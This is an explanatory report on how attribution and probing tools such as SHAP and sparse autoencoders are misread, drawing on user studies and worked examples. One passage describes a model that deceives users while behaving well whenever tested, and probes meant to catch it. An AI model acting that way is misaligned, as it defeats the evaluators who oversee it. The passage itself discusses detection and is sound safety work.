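# How interpretability tools are misused outside specialist research groups

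## What do attribution and probing tools measure, and who uses them?

Interpretability tools are methods for examining how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Reading the model directly rarely helps, because a neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with numbers set by training. Nobody writes down the rule it uses to turn a chest X-ray into a diagnosis. Two kinds of tools have spread well beyond the researchers who invented them. Attribution tools score how much each input contributed to one output, relative to some comparison point. Probes test what information a network's internal activity carries.

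Attribution and probing tools serve different purposes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces most attribution methods to the question of why a model made a particular decision. Probes are part of work on a network's internals, where the goal is to explain how the network solves a whole class of problems.

### Attribution: sharing out one prediction

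The best-known attribution tool is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for a given case and a base value, which is the prediction without any information about the case. SHAP starts at the base value, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each change in the prediction to the input just revealed. The credits depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so an input's SHAP value is its average credit over every possible order.

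In an invented example, a hospital model predicts a patient's risk of deterioration from two signs, fever and low blood pressure. It gives a risk of 10% with neither sign, 20% with fever alone, 30% with low blood pressure alone and 80% with both. For a patient with both signs, there are 70 points above the 10% baseline to divide between the two.

| Order in which the signs are added | Credit to fever | Credit to low blood pressure |
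|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 60 (from 20% to 80%) |
| Low blood pressure first | 50 (from 30% to 80%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Average | 30 | 40 |

For any number of inputs, the Shapley formula does the same job:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when input *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, so fever gets ½(20 − 10) + ½(80 − 30) = 30.

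Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that two importance measures built into popular software for tree-based models violate the last condition, so a feature's importance can drop when the model comes to rely on it more.

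A naive calculation has to go through every possible group of inputs, and twenty inputs form more than a million groups. The same paper gives a faster algorithm for tree-based models, which took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction made by 1,000 trees from 100 inputs. That is fast enough to attach an explanation to every case routinely.

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to calculate a prediction when an input is "unknown". Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results. The scores therefore depend on which reference group the values come from and how they are drawn. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe two ways to draw them and find problems with both. If the values have to fit what is already known about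 the case, an input that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. If they don't have to fit, the software runs the model on combinations that never occur in reality, where its outputs mean little.

Some other attribution methods are older than SHAP. LIME varies the inputs of one case many times and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, using the formula's coefficients as the scores. For images, attribution scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the high-scoring regions. Grad-CAM produces a coarse saliency map by weighting the image patterns in a late layer of the network by how strongly each affects the score for a chosen label. A bright patch over the left lung shows that the region scored high, but not which property of the region mattered.

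For the patient with two signs, removing the fever lowers the predicted risk by 50 points, to the 30% the model gives for low blood pressure alone. A reader who sees "fever: 30 points" on a chart may wrongly expect a drop of only 30 points, to 50%. Removing the low blood pressure lowers the prediction by 60 points, although its score is 40. The two drops add up to 110 points, when there were only 70 to share, because 40 of the points arise only when both signs are present, and removing either sign removes all 40. SHAP splits those 40 evenly, so fever gets its own 10 plus 20, and low blood pressure gets its own 20 plus 20. The calculation is correct, but a SHAP score measures a sign's share of the 70 points rather than the effect of removing that sign.

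In some models the two quantities are equal, which may be why the misreading feels so natural. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how far the prediction would move if the input went back to its average. Anyone who learned on such models picked up a habit that works there but fails once inputs interact, and capturing interactions is a large part of the reason for using complex models. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which the model computes x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the three inputs are independent with an average of zero, and all of them equal 1 in the case to be explained. Each input gets the same score, yet changing x₂ or x₃ moves the output twice as far as changing x₁ by the same amount.

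SHAP's scores matched ordinary intuitions about credit in a small user study by Lundberg, Erion and Lee. They showed 34 people, not selected for expertise in machine learning, a decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's disease risk from a prior of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, the same split SHAP gives. Removing either symptom drops the tree's prediction from 80 to about zero, but the participants were not asked about that. A person can find the scores reasonable and still be badly wrong about what the model would predict for a patient with a cough but no fever.

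Neither the 30 nor the 50 measures what treating the fever would do. A drug that lowers the temperature changes the model's input but may leave the infection untreated. SHAP's documentation includes a warning on this point, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product, so they knew the true causes of renewal, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The SHAP values for "bugs reported" were higher for customers who reported more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into one made renewal less likely, but heavy users, who liked the product, reported more bugs. Discounts appeared to reduce renewal when they slightly increased it, because the sales staff had offered the biggest ones to the least interested customers. The estimated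 effect of the economy, which was unrelated to the other inputs, was about right. Nothing in the SHAP chart distinguishes these three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose.

### Probes: what can be read, and what the network uses

A probe is a simple classifier trained on another network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which comes from research on language. A researcher runs the network on examples with known labels, such as statements known to be true or false, and records the numbers that some layer produces for each one. The researcher then trains a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from those numbers, and tests it on new examples. The network stays frozen throughout. If the classifier does well, the label can be decoded from that layer.

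Information can be decodable from a network that doesn't use it. For example, a network could take in a patient's sex and temperature, carry both to its middle layer, and then multiply the number for sex by zero before calculating the patient's risk. A probe on the middle layer would identify the patient's sex every time, but the predicted risk would be the same for a man and a woman with the same temperature.

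Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output. They recommend that researchers treat a probe's success as a hypothesis, then test it by changing or erasing the information and checking whether the output changes.

In medical imaging, several teams have found that networks trained on X-rays carry information about a patient's race, sex and age. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes the usual method, a logistic regression trained on the second-to-last layer of a frozen model, and compares the result with the guesses of three radiologists on 480 images. Finding that a network encodes race does not show that race drives its diagnoses. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* nevertheless has a section headed "Algorithmic encoding of attributes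 leads to fairness gaps". Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, writing that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers rely on the information that probes can read from a model, using 230,697 images from 60,518 patients. They first measured how well a probe could read each of 24 patient characteristics from a model's internal activity. Then they subtracted the part of the activity that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, retrained a classifier on what remained to detect findings such as pneumonia, and recorded how much worse it did. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance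 that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. How well a probe could read a characteristic was a poor guide to how much the classifier relied on it. Sex was the easiest to read, at 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. The largest drop, 0.018, came from removing heart failure, which was harder to read, at 0.774.

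The study removed each characteristic linearly, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex from the remaining activity at 0.97. Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five characteristics with a nonlinear method and got the same ranking, but they call their measure associational and do not claim to have shown what causes a prediction. An auditor would also be wrong to infer from a model's low use of race that it treats racial groups alike. Removing race reduced performance by only 0.0015 on average, yet the gap in accuracy between racial groups averaged 0.069.

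A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this limit. A language model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, and an SAE is a second, small network trained to separate them. It converts the activity of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the original activity from that list. It is trained to make the rebuild accurate while keeping nearly all the numbers at zero at any moment. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature. A person or another AI system then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a short label, such as "deception" or "legal language".

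The label is therefore a guess at what a set of examples has in common, and, as with a probe, it is unclear whether the network uses what the feature marks. SAEs also leave out some of the network's activity. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction of it, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-style text had one. So a search that finds no feature for a concept may only reflect what the SAE was trained on.

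### Who uses the tools

The people who build models were the first to use these tools. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks that assess credit risk and healthcare firms that predict deaths and hospital workload. They grouped the people involved with a model into builders, "breakers" who look for its faults, and consumers who act on its output. All three groups exchanged explanations, which built trust between colleagues as well as in the model.

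*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that practitioners have been working such toolkits into their daily operations since 2023. They increasingly customise SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight the features that matter most to their audience. This is a sensible way to communicate, but it means that a chart given to a manager may show only what somebody selected from the tool's output.

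Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Attribution was the most popular class, used by 70.6% of respondents, who named 16 different techniques. Respondents had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%); 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Eight people, almost a quarter, had either not evaluated faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matched what the model computes, or had assumed it, and 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Three in four still found the explanations at least moderately helpful. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but since these respondents already had experience with the methods, there is little reason to expect better habits from newcomers.

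Newcomers no longer need to program to use these tools. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reports a user study of DashAI, a platform where people run SHAP and two other explanation methods through a graphical interface. Participants watched a video demonstrating how to set up the tools and interpret the results, then applied the tools to a model's output.

Clinical researchers now use these tools themselves. Kim and colleagues' team includes members of two hospital radiology departments. Compliance staff at lenders have to give reasons for refusing an applicant, and a ranked list of SHAP values looks much like a list of reasons. Regulators are learning about the tools too. In February 2026 the computer scientist Raymond Sheh gave a talk, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, to a book club at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance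 regulators. The talk included just enough mathematics to support an intuition.

Safety evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, want to use probes and SAEs to find signs of deception in a model's internal activity, because a model that deceives its users might still behave well whenever it is being tested. Sharkey and colleagues think that such checks are feasible even with tools that only pick up correlations. A detector that fires both when a model recognises deception in a text and when it is deceiving someone would still catch the second case. This is a fair defence of using probes as alarms, provided that somebody investigates when they fire, but it gives much less support to the conclusion that a model is honest when they don't.

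By far the largest group may be people who never use the tools themselves and see only their output. They include doctors who see a bar chart beside a risk score, borrowers who have been refused a loan, and readers of system cards, in which AI developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Without Usefulness* that understanding SHAP's output requires statistical literacy that domain experts, decision makers and regulators typically lack. One response has been to have a language model rewrite the scores as a paragraph of plain prose, so the reader may not see the numbers at all.

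These readers have practical questions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A loan applicant wants to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan, and a doctor wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change the prediction. Neither can get the answer from a SHAP value, though it looks as if they might.

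Misusing an interpretability tool means drawing a conclusion that its output does not support, whether or not the tool ran correctly. The doctor who takes "fever: 30 points" to mean that the prediction would have been 50% without the fever has misused a correct SHAP value. A colleague who prescribes a drug for the fever because of the chart has also misused it, even if the patient recovers, since the chart gave no grounds for expecting recovery. Calling this misuse does not assign blame, as the chart's designer may have labelled the bar "impact" or the vendor's manual may have suggested the reading. The same output can be sound evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. If a probe predicts sex from an X-ray model's internal data with a score of 0.942, that is good evidence that the data contains this information, so a hospital has reason to worry about privacy if it shares the data.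 It is not evidence that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

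## Do trained users read the outputs correctly?

Even trained data scientists often misunderstand the charts that attribution tools produce, and many who read a chart correctly still overlook the fault it shows. The best-known evidence comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study of data scientists using two popular tools on a model with known faults.

### What eleven data scientists missed

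Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they have when building models. They then built an exercise around six common problems and recruited 11 people for it, from interns to researchers. The participants explored a dataset and a trained model in a notebook, a document that runs code and displays the results. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

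Five participants used SHAP to examine a model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which scores each input separately and adds up the scores. Because each score depends on a single input, software can draw it as a curve, and together the curves show the whole model. Everyone had a printed tutorial and time to explore before answering ten questions, six of which pointed them towards the problems from the interviews.

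| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of the high earners had their age replaced by 38, the average | 4 |
| Change over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed as different kinds of work | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education entered twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
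| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four broad bands | 3 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, although the counts in the table give 2.6. The marking was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a call for more testing, counted as a success. The average also includes two items that were questions rather than faults in the data, about 1994 and the 20 misclassified people, which account for 18 of the 29 successes. On the remaining four problems, the 11 participants noticed something wrong in 11 of 44 cases. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

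Anyone could see the altered ages. The researchers had given so many high earners the age of 38 that the model learned to treat it as a sign of a high income, and its predictions spiked at that age. One participant saw from the GAM chart that 38 had the strongest positive influence, admitted they didn't know why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the ages, got the same result as SHAP, declared "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so its agreement with SHAP didn't show that the data were sound.

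Some of this trust rested on the tools' reputation. One participant admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool displayed them for a reason. Two others largely gave up on their tool. One complained that the GAM software drew pictures without interpreting them. The other realised partway through that SHAP's numbers were easy to misread, wanted to go back and check every answer, and came to doubt that the tool added much. That participant had also noticed that the charts used different scales. Many participants missed this, so they misjudged how much each input contributed. The two participants' doubts were reasonable, but giving up on the tool meant losing a chart that could have exposed the altered ages.

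### What happened when the names were swapped

Kaur and colleagues then used the same data, models and tools in an online survey completed by 197 people with machine-learning experience. Half of them, chosen at random, saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. If people were checking the explanations against what they know about income, they should have found these charts less convincing.

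People who saw the swapped names were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as everyone else and no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of respondents rated the model's readiness as low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds thought it was ready.

The swap also didn't change people's confidence in the explanations, which is odd because the researchers had broken only the explanations and left the models unchanged. Respondents who saw an implausible chart rated the model lower but still trusted the chart.

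A more charitable reading is that respondents were willing to deploy the models because of their performance, which the swap did not affect. One respondent gave the performance figures as the reason for wanting to try the model in practice. Someone who decides for that reason has no reason to change their mind when the chart changes. But the explanation then plays no part in the decision, and a company that lists it among its safeguards is mistaken. Other respondents did rely on the charts. One person with swapped SHAP charts used the inputs to describe a married, white, college-educated man or woman in a full-time private-sector job who has a high income, which "makes actual sense". With about 50 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a small effect on willingness to deploy.

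GAM users did better than SHAP users on four questions about what the charts displayed, such as which input ranked third. They were more confident in their understanding, found the task less demanding, and lost more confidence in the model when the names were wrong. This is some evidence for using models simple enough to plot directly. But the two groups saw different charts as well as different models, so this comparison of two software packages can't isolate the effect of the simpler model.

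Most people did not properly understand the numbers from either package. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, 5.6% of respondents described it accurately and another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete answer. Another 54.6% did not understand it at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. For charts that summarise the whole model, only 1.9% gave an accurate description. So a person can correctly pick out the third-longest bar without knowing what its length means.

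### Ready-made charts and quick answers

The 2020 study had no comparison group working without the tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added one. They suspected that practitioners with limited time and attention stop at the first answer that seems good enough, as people do in most decisions. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and randomly split 119 practitioners, who averaged 40 months of machine learning practice, into five groups.

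All five groups worked with the census data, including the altered ages and the doubled education input. One group had an ordinary notebook without ready-made explanations. Two groups had static charts, one group's from a GAM and the other's from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, built on the GAM, and Google's What-If Tool, which used SHAP. These tools let them filter the data and change a person's details to see how the prediction changed.

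Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Each question had two correct options and three wrong ones: one suggested by a glance at the chart, one suggested by common beliefs about income, and one that was simply wrong. For one question, people had to identify what the model had predicted for a particular person. A correct answer was that it predicted a high income because the positive scores outweighed the negative ones. A tempting wrong answer was that it predicted a low income because the person had never married.

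| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The four groups with interpretability tools finished much sooner and scored 15 to 18 percentage points lower. Two of the five options were correct, so blind guessing would have scored 40%, and the tool users barely beat that. They weren't guessing, though, since they chose the simply wrong option only 15% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The tempting wrong answers pulled their scores down.

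Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. Participants found them more work than the static charts, and one called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate", but their answers were no more accurate. The GAM's advantage from the earlier survey also disappeared. Its charts may be easier to read, but people who used them did hardly any better than SHAP users on questions about the data and the model.

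This experiment supports the claim that people stop looking sooner when they are given a finished chart than when they have to produce one themselves. It doesn't show that people are better off without explanations, because the comparison group had access to some. Its notebook included code for ranking the inputs and a link to software that explains single predictions, and the hint for the question about one person's prediction contained the chart itself. Members of this group had to assemble their explanations, so they must have spent some of their extra minutes writing code. They also read more documentation.

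Practitioners who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were only slightly less likely to accept the wrong answer that a glance at the chart suggested, and they took shortcuts as often as anyone else. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory, a way to find hypotheses for later studies, so the result is tentative.

### Reading a chart and judging a model

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants thought aloud while they explored the data, then answered ten multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, but their confidence was nearly the same, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

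Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style more than ability. Novices studied every chart closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the charts before answering. Experts looked at one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest and relied on their own hypotheses. The novices' approach suited many of the questions, which tested whether people could tell chart types apart or interpret their colours and value ranges.

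The gap may be due to chance in who took part. It is less than one question out of ten, and with groups this small and scores this spread out, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, as large as the gap. The expert and novice labels are also imprecise. The researchers set the threshold for an expert at 67% on a test of AI knowledge, then reclassified people whose experience, as described in interviews, did not match their score. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above the threshold, and one expert had scored 45%. It is safer to conclude that the experts showed no advantage than that the novices were better.

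The participants' spoken comments are more informative than the scores. Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data and to base explanations on it, such as that passengers with expensive tickets had better access to lifeboats. One recalled from a chart that men were more likely to survive, although on the Titanic women were, and then used this to confirm the prediction for an individual passenger.

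Experts were more sceptical, and some of their doubts were well founded. One wanted to know whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, meaning how fast the prediction changes as the input changes. It is the input's contribution to one prediction, not a slope, and anyone who can't find that out is right to hesitate. But several experts blamed SHAP for signs of bias that came from the data or the model, and took those signs as a reason to ignore the tool. Only two recognised that the charts had helped reveal the problem. The others made the opposite mistake to the survey respondents who blamed the model for a broken chart.

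Reading a chart means working out what the tool has calculated, but judging whether the model has learned something sound requires knowledge from outside the chart: how the data arose, what is plausible, and what the tool leaves out. The participant who accepted the spike at 38 read the chart correctly but misjudged the model. Confidence seems to relate differently to these two skills. In the 2020 survey, people who read the charts more accurately were more confident that they understood them (correlation 0.49). In the 2024 experiment, people who gave more accurate answers about the data and the model were less confident in those answers (correlation −0.25) and more inclined to suspect errors in the data. The two studies asked different people different questions, but the pattern makes sense if people can tell whether they have understood a chart but not whether they have understood the model.

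People without training make a similar error. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about three kinds of explanation for a credit decision. Participants generally understood what an explanation covered, but when asked about something it left out, they often invented an answer without noticing that the information was missing. For example, some used curves showing how a prediction changes with one input to work out which inputs mattered most.

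Reading a chart more accurately can still improve judgement when the chart shows the fault and the reader knows what a fault looks like. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts explanations of biased models, produced by SHAP, LIME and other tools. The better people understood the explanations, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted the models. Redesigning the charts to be easier to understand also lowered trust, so the link appears to be causal. Most people will recognise that a loan model shouldn't use race, but it takes more knowledge of data to be suspicious of an unusual number of 38-year-olds.

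### More confidence, no more accuracy

Data scientists usually examine a model before anyone relies on it, while fraud analysts and loan officers use explanations later, to decide individual cases. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether SHAP-style explanations help with such decisions. Most of the team work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, which covered card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and the health of pregnant women. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the others already knew about machine learning and Shapley values.

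For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest scores and a few short sentences generated from them. They marked the case as a risk or not, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values, which differ mainly in what the software substitutes for an "unknown" input. The screen looked the same for all eight, and participants did not know which version they were seeing.

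None of the eight versions made decisions reliably more accurate than having no explanation. Three clearly raised confidence, with the odds of a higher confidence rating 49% to 58% greater than without an explanation. People got cases wrong more often the further the model's score was from the truth, whether or not they saw an explanation.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. Their data are consistent with this bias but do not establish it. Accuracy did not measurably fall, and the study did not separately measure whether people followed wrong scores more often when given an explanation. The estimates are also imprecise enough that any one version could have moderately helped or harmed accuracy. The evidence that explanations can raise confidence is stronger than the evidence that they leave accuracy unchanged.

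The team also found that the usual mathematical measures of an explanation's quality, including its faithfulness to the model, did not predict how clear people found it or how confident they felt. An explanation can match the model closely, and so score well on faithfulness, but still be hard to follow. A vendor therefore can't cite a good faithfulness score as evidence that the explanations will help users.

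### From experiments to real work

These studies are only partly independent. Harmanpreet Kaur is an author of the 2020, 2024 and 2026 studies of data scientists, and the first two use almost the same data and the same altered ages. This makes those two easy to compare, but anything unusual about the exercise could skew both results. The closest observations come from the smallest groups, 11 people in one study and 23 in another.

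The subject matter was also familiar, which may have inflated the errors. Most people have views about who earns a high salary, and many know that women and children went first into the Titanic's lifeboats. Such beliefs make it easy to find a convincing explanation for almost any chart. A data scientist who knows an employer's records well might spot a suspicious spike, but people working with unfamiliar data would have fewer grounds for objecting to an incorrect chart.

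Participants in the three studies of data scientists had little at stake. They received a flat payment of $20 to $40, and those who gave high-quality written answers in the 2020 survey were entered in a raffle for three pairs of headphones, but nobody faced consequences from the model they approved. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding good performance might have improved the results, and cite a maze experiment in which changing the rewards and the difficulty reduced over-reliance on AI. Real work has higher stakes, but it also has deadlines, whereas the participants in these studies could take as long as they liked.

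Practice might help too. Novices in the Titanic study misread the denser charts at first but improved within a session of about an hour. People in the study with fraud analysts became faster as they reviewed more cases, but no more accurate.

The best way to find out is to test people on their own work. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested fraud analysts with a deployed fraud-prevention system, using payments the model was unsure about. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the analysts were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, later recruited the same analysts for an experiment that followed the goals of the real job more closely, because simplified tasks can misrepresent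 how useful an explanation is. Both experiments cover only fraud review, and experiments on clinicians test a different kind of expertise.

The exercises were easier than real work in one important way. Kaur and colleagues asked their 11 participants directly about the relationship between age and income, and about each of the other inputs the researchers had tampered with. A data scientist checking a model before release doesn't get such prompts. Even with this help, participants noticed the faults in the data only a quarter of the time. So if a trained team looks through the SHAP charts and reports nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that the model is sound.

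## How do default settings change the answer?

The tutorial *beeswarm plot*, in SHAP's documentation, uses three lines of code to chart which inputs drive a model's predictions of income. The first line gives the software a trained model and a table of census data, the second calculates the scores, and the third draws the chart. The software's defaults determine the reference group, the units of the scores, the treatment of correlated inputs, the number of samples and how many inputs appear on the chart. The finished chart shows few of these choices, although some of them can change which input ranks first.

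Some defaults only add noise. The software estimates a quantity from a random sample, so the estimate varies slightly between runs, and a larger sample reduces the variation. Other defaults determine which quantity the software estimates. Two settings can then give different answers that are both correct, so more computation won't make them agree.

### One applicant, three explanations

In an invented example, a lender scores loan applicants with a simple formula:

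$$\text{score}=0.02\times\text{income}-0.03\times\text{debt}+0.05\times\text{years of credit history}$$

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 30, debts of 20 and two years of history scores 0.10, and the lender refuses the loan. If the software treats the inputs as independent, each SHAP value is again the input's weight times the applicant's value minus the average, now taken over the reference group. If the reference group is all applicants, the SHAP value for income is 0.02 × (30 − 50) = −0.40.

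| Reference (income, debt, years) | Income | Debt | Years of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (50, 15, 6) | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Approved applicants near the cut-off (34, 10, 5) | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.53 |
| Zero for every input (0, 0, 0) | +0.60 | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

This applicant scores badly mainly because of low income when compared with all applicants, but mainly because of debt when compared with people who narrowly got a loan. The model and the applicant are the same in both comparisons. The first explains why the applicant scored below average, and the second explains what separated them from people who were barely approved. A refused applicant probably cares more about the second, but software that takes its reference group from the whole dataset gives the first.

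By default, SHAP's tool for tree-based models checks that the scores add up to the model's output. This catches programming errors but not an unsuitable reference group. Each row of the table adds up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, so all three rows would pass.

The last row compares the applicant with an imaginary person who has no income, debt or credit history, so income now counts in the applicant's favour. Few people would choose this comparison for a loan, but an all-zero baseline is common in gradient methods, which calculate scores from how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. One of them, integrated gradients, multiplies each input's difference from the baseline by the average response between the baseline and the actual value. In a photograph, zero usually means black, so a black pixel matches the baseline and scores zero,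 even if the model's answer depends on that region being dark. If the analyst has rescaled the data so that every input averages zero, the same baseline represents an average case and is much easier to defend.

### Settings that change the question

If the user doesn't supply a reference group, SHAP's tool for tree-based models uses the model's record of how many training cases went down each branch. If the user does supply data, the tool compares against those cases and also changes how it handles correlated inputs. It has made that change automatically since version 0.47, released in March 2025.

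The second change matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose that people with an income of 30 have an average of three years of credit history, compared with six for all applicants. If the software ignores this link, revealing the applicant's income first lowers the expected score by 0.40. If it takes the link into account, the low income also makes a short history more likely, which lowers the expected score by another 0.15. Income then gets −0.55, and the history, when revealed next, gets only −0.05 instead of −0.20. SHAP ignores such links if the user supplies a table of data. Otherwise it follows the trees, so the values it averages over depend partly on the inputs already revealed. Adding or removing the table can therefore change two things at once. SHAP also has an option that clusters correlated inputs and uses those clusters when it hides values.

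The R package kernelshap, which calculates SHAP values, has a different default. If the user doesn't choose a reference group, it takes 200 rows from the cases it is explaining, according to its manual on RDocumentation. This default is harmless when those cases are a fair sample of everyone. But an analyst who wants to explain refusals may load only the refused applicants, and the software then compares them with one another. If the refused applicants in the loan example had averages of 28, 22 and 2, the applicant's income would score +0.04 and the debt +0.06. The chart would show debt as the application's greatest strength, even though it was part of the reason for the refusal.

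SHAP's default units can also confuse readers because they depend on the model. For a yes-or-no model from the XGBoost library, SHAP gives scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a random forest from the scikit-learn library, it gives scores in probabilities. Two charts of the same loan data can look alike, but a bar of length 0.3 means 30 percentage points on the random forest chart and an amount that varies from person to person on the XGBoost chart. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% to only 2.7%.

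The choice of units can also change how the inputs rank in importance. Suppose one input adds 1 to the log-odds of defaulting for loan applicants whose risk is about 1%, and another adds 0.5 for an equally large group whose risk is about 50%. In log-odds, the first input looks twice as important. In probabilities, it raises the risk by less than 2 percentage points, while the second raises it by 12. Log-odds suit someone studying the model's arithmetic, while someone estimating how many applicants will default is better served by probabilities. For tree-based models, SHAP offers probabilities only with the method of handling correlated inputs that requires the user to supply data, so a user who wants to change the units may have to change the reference group too.

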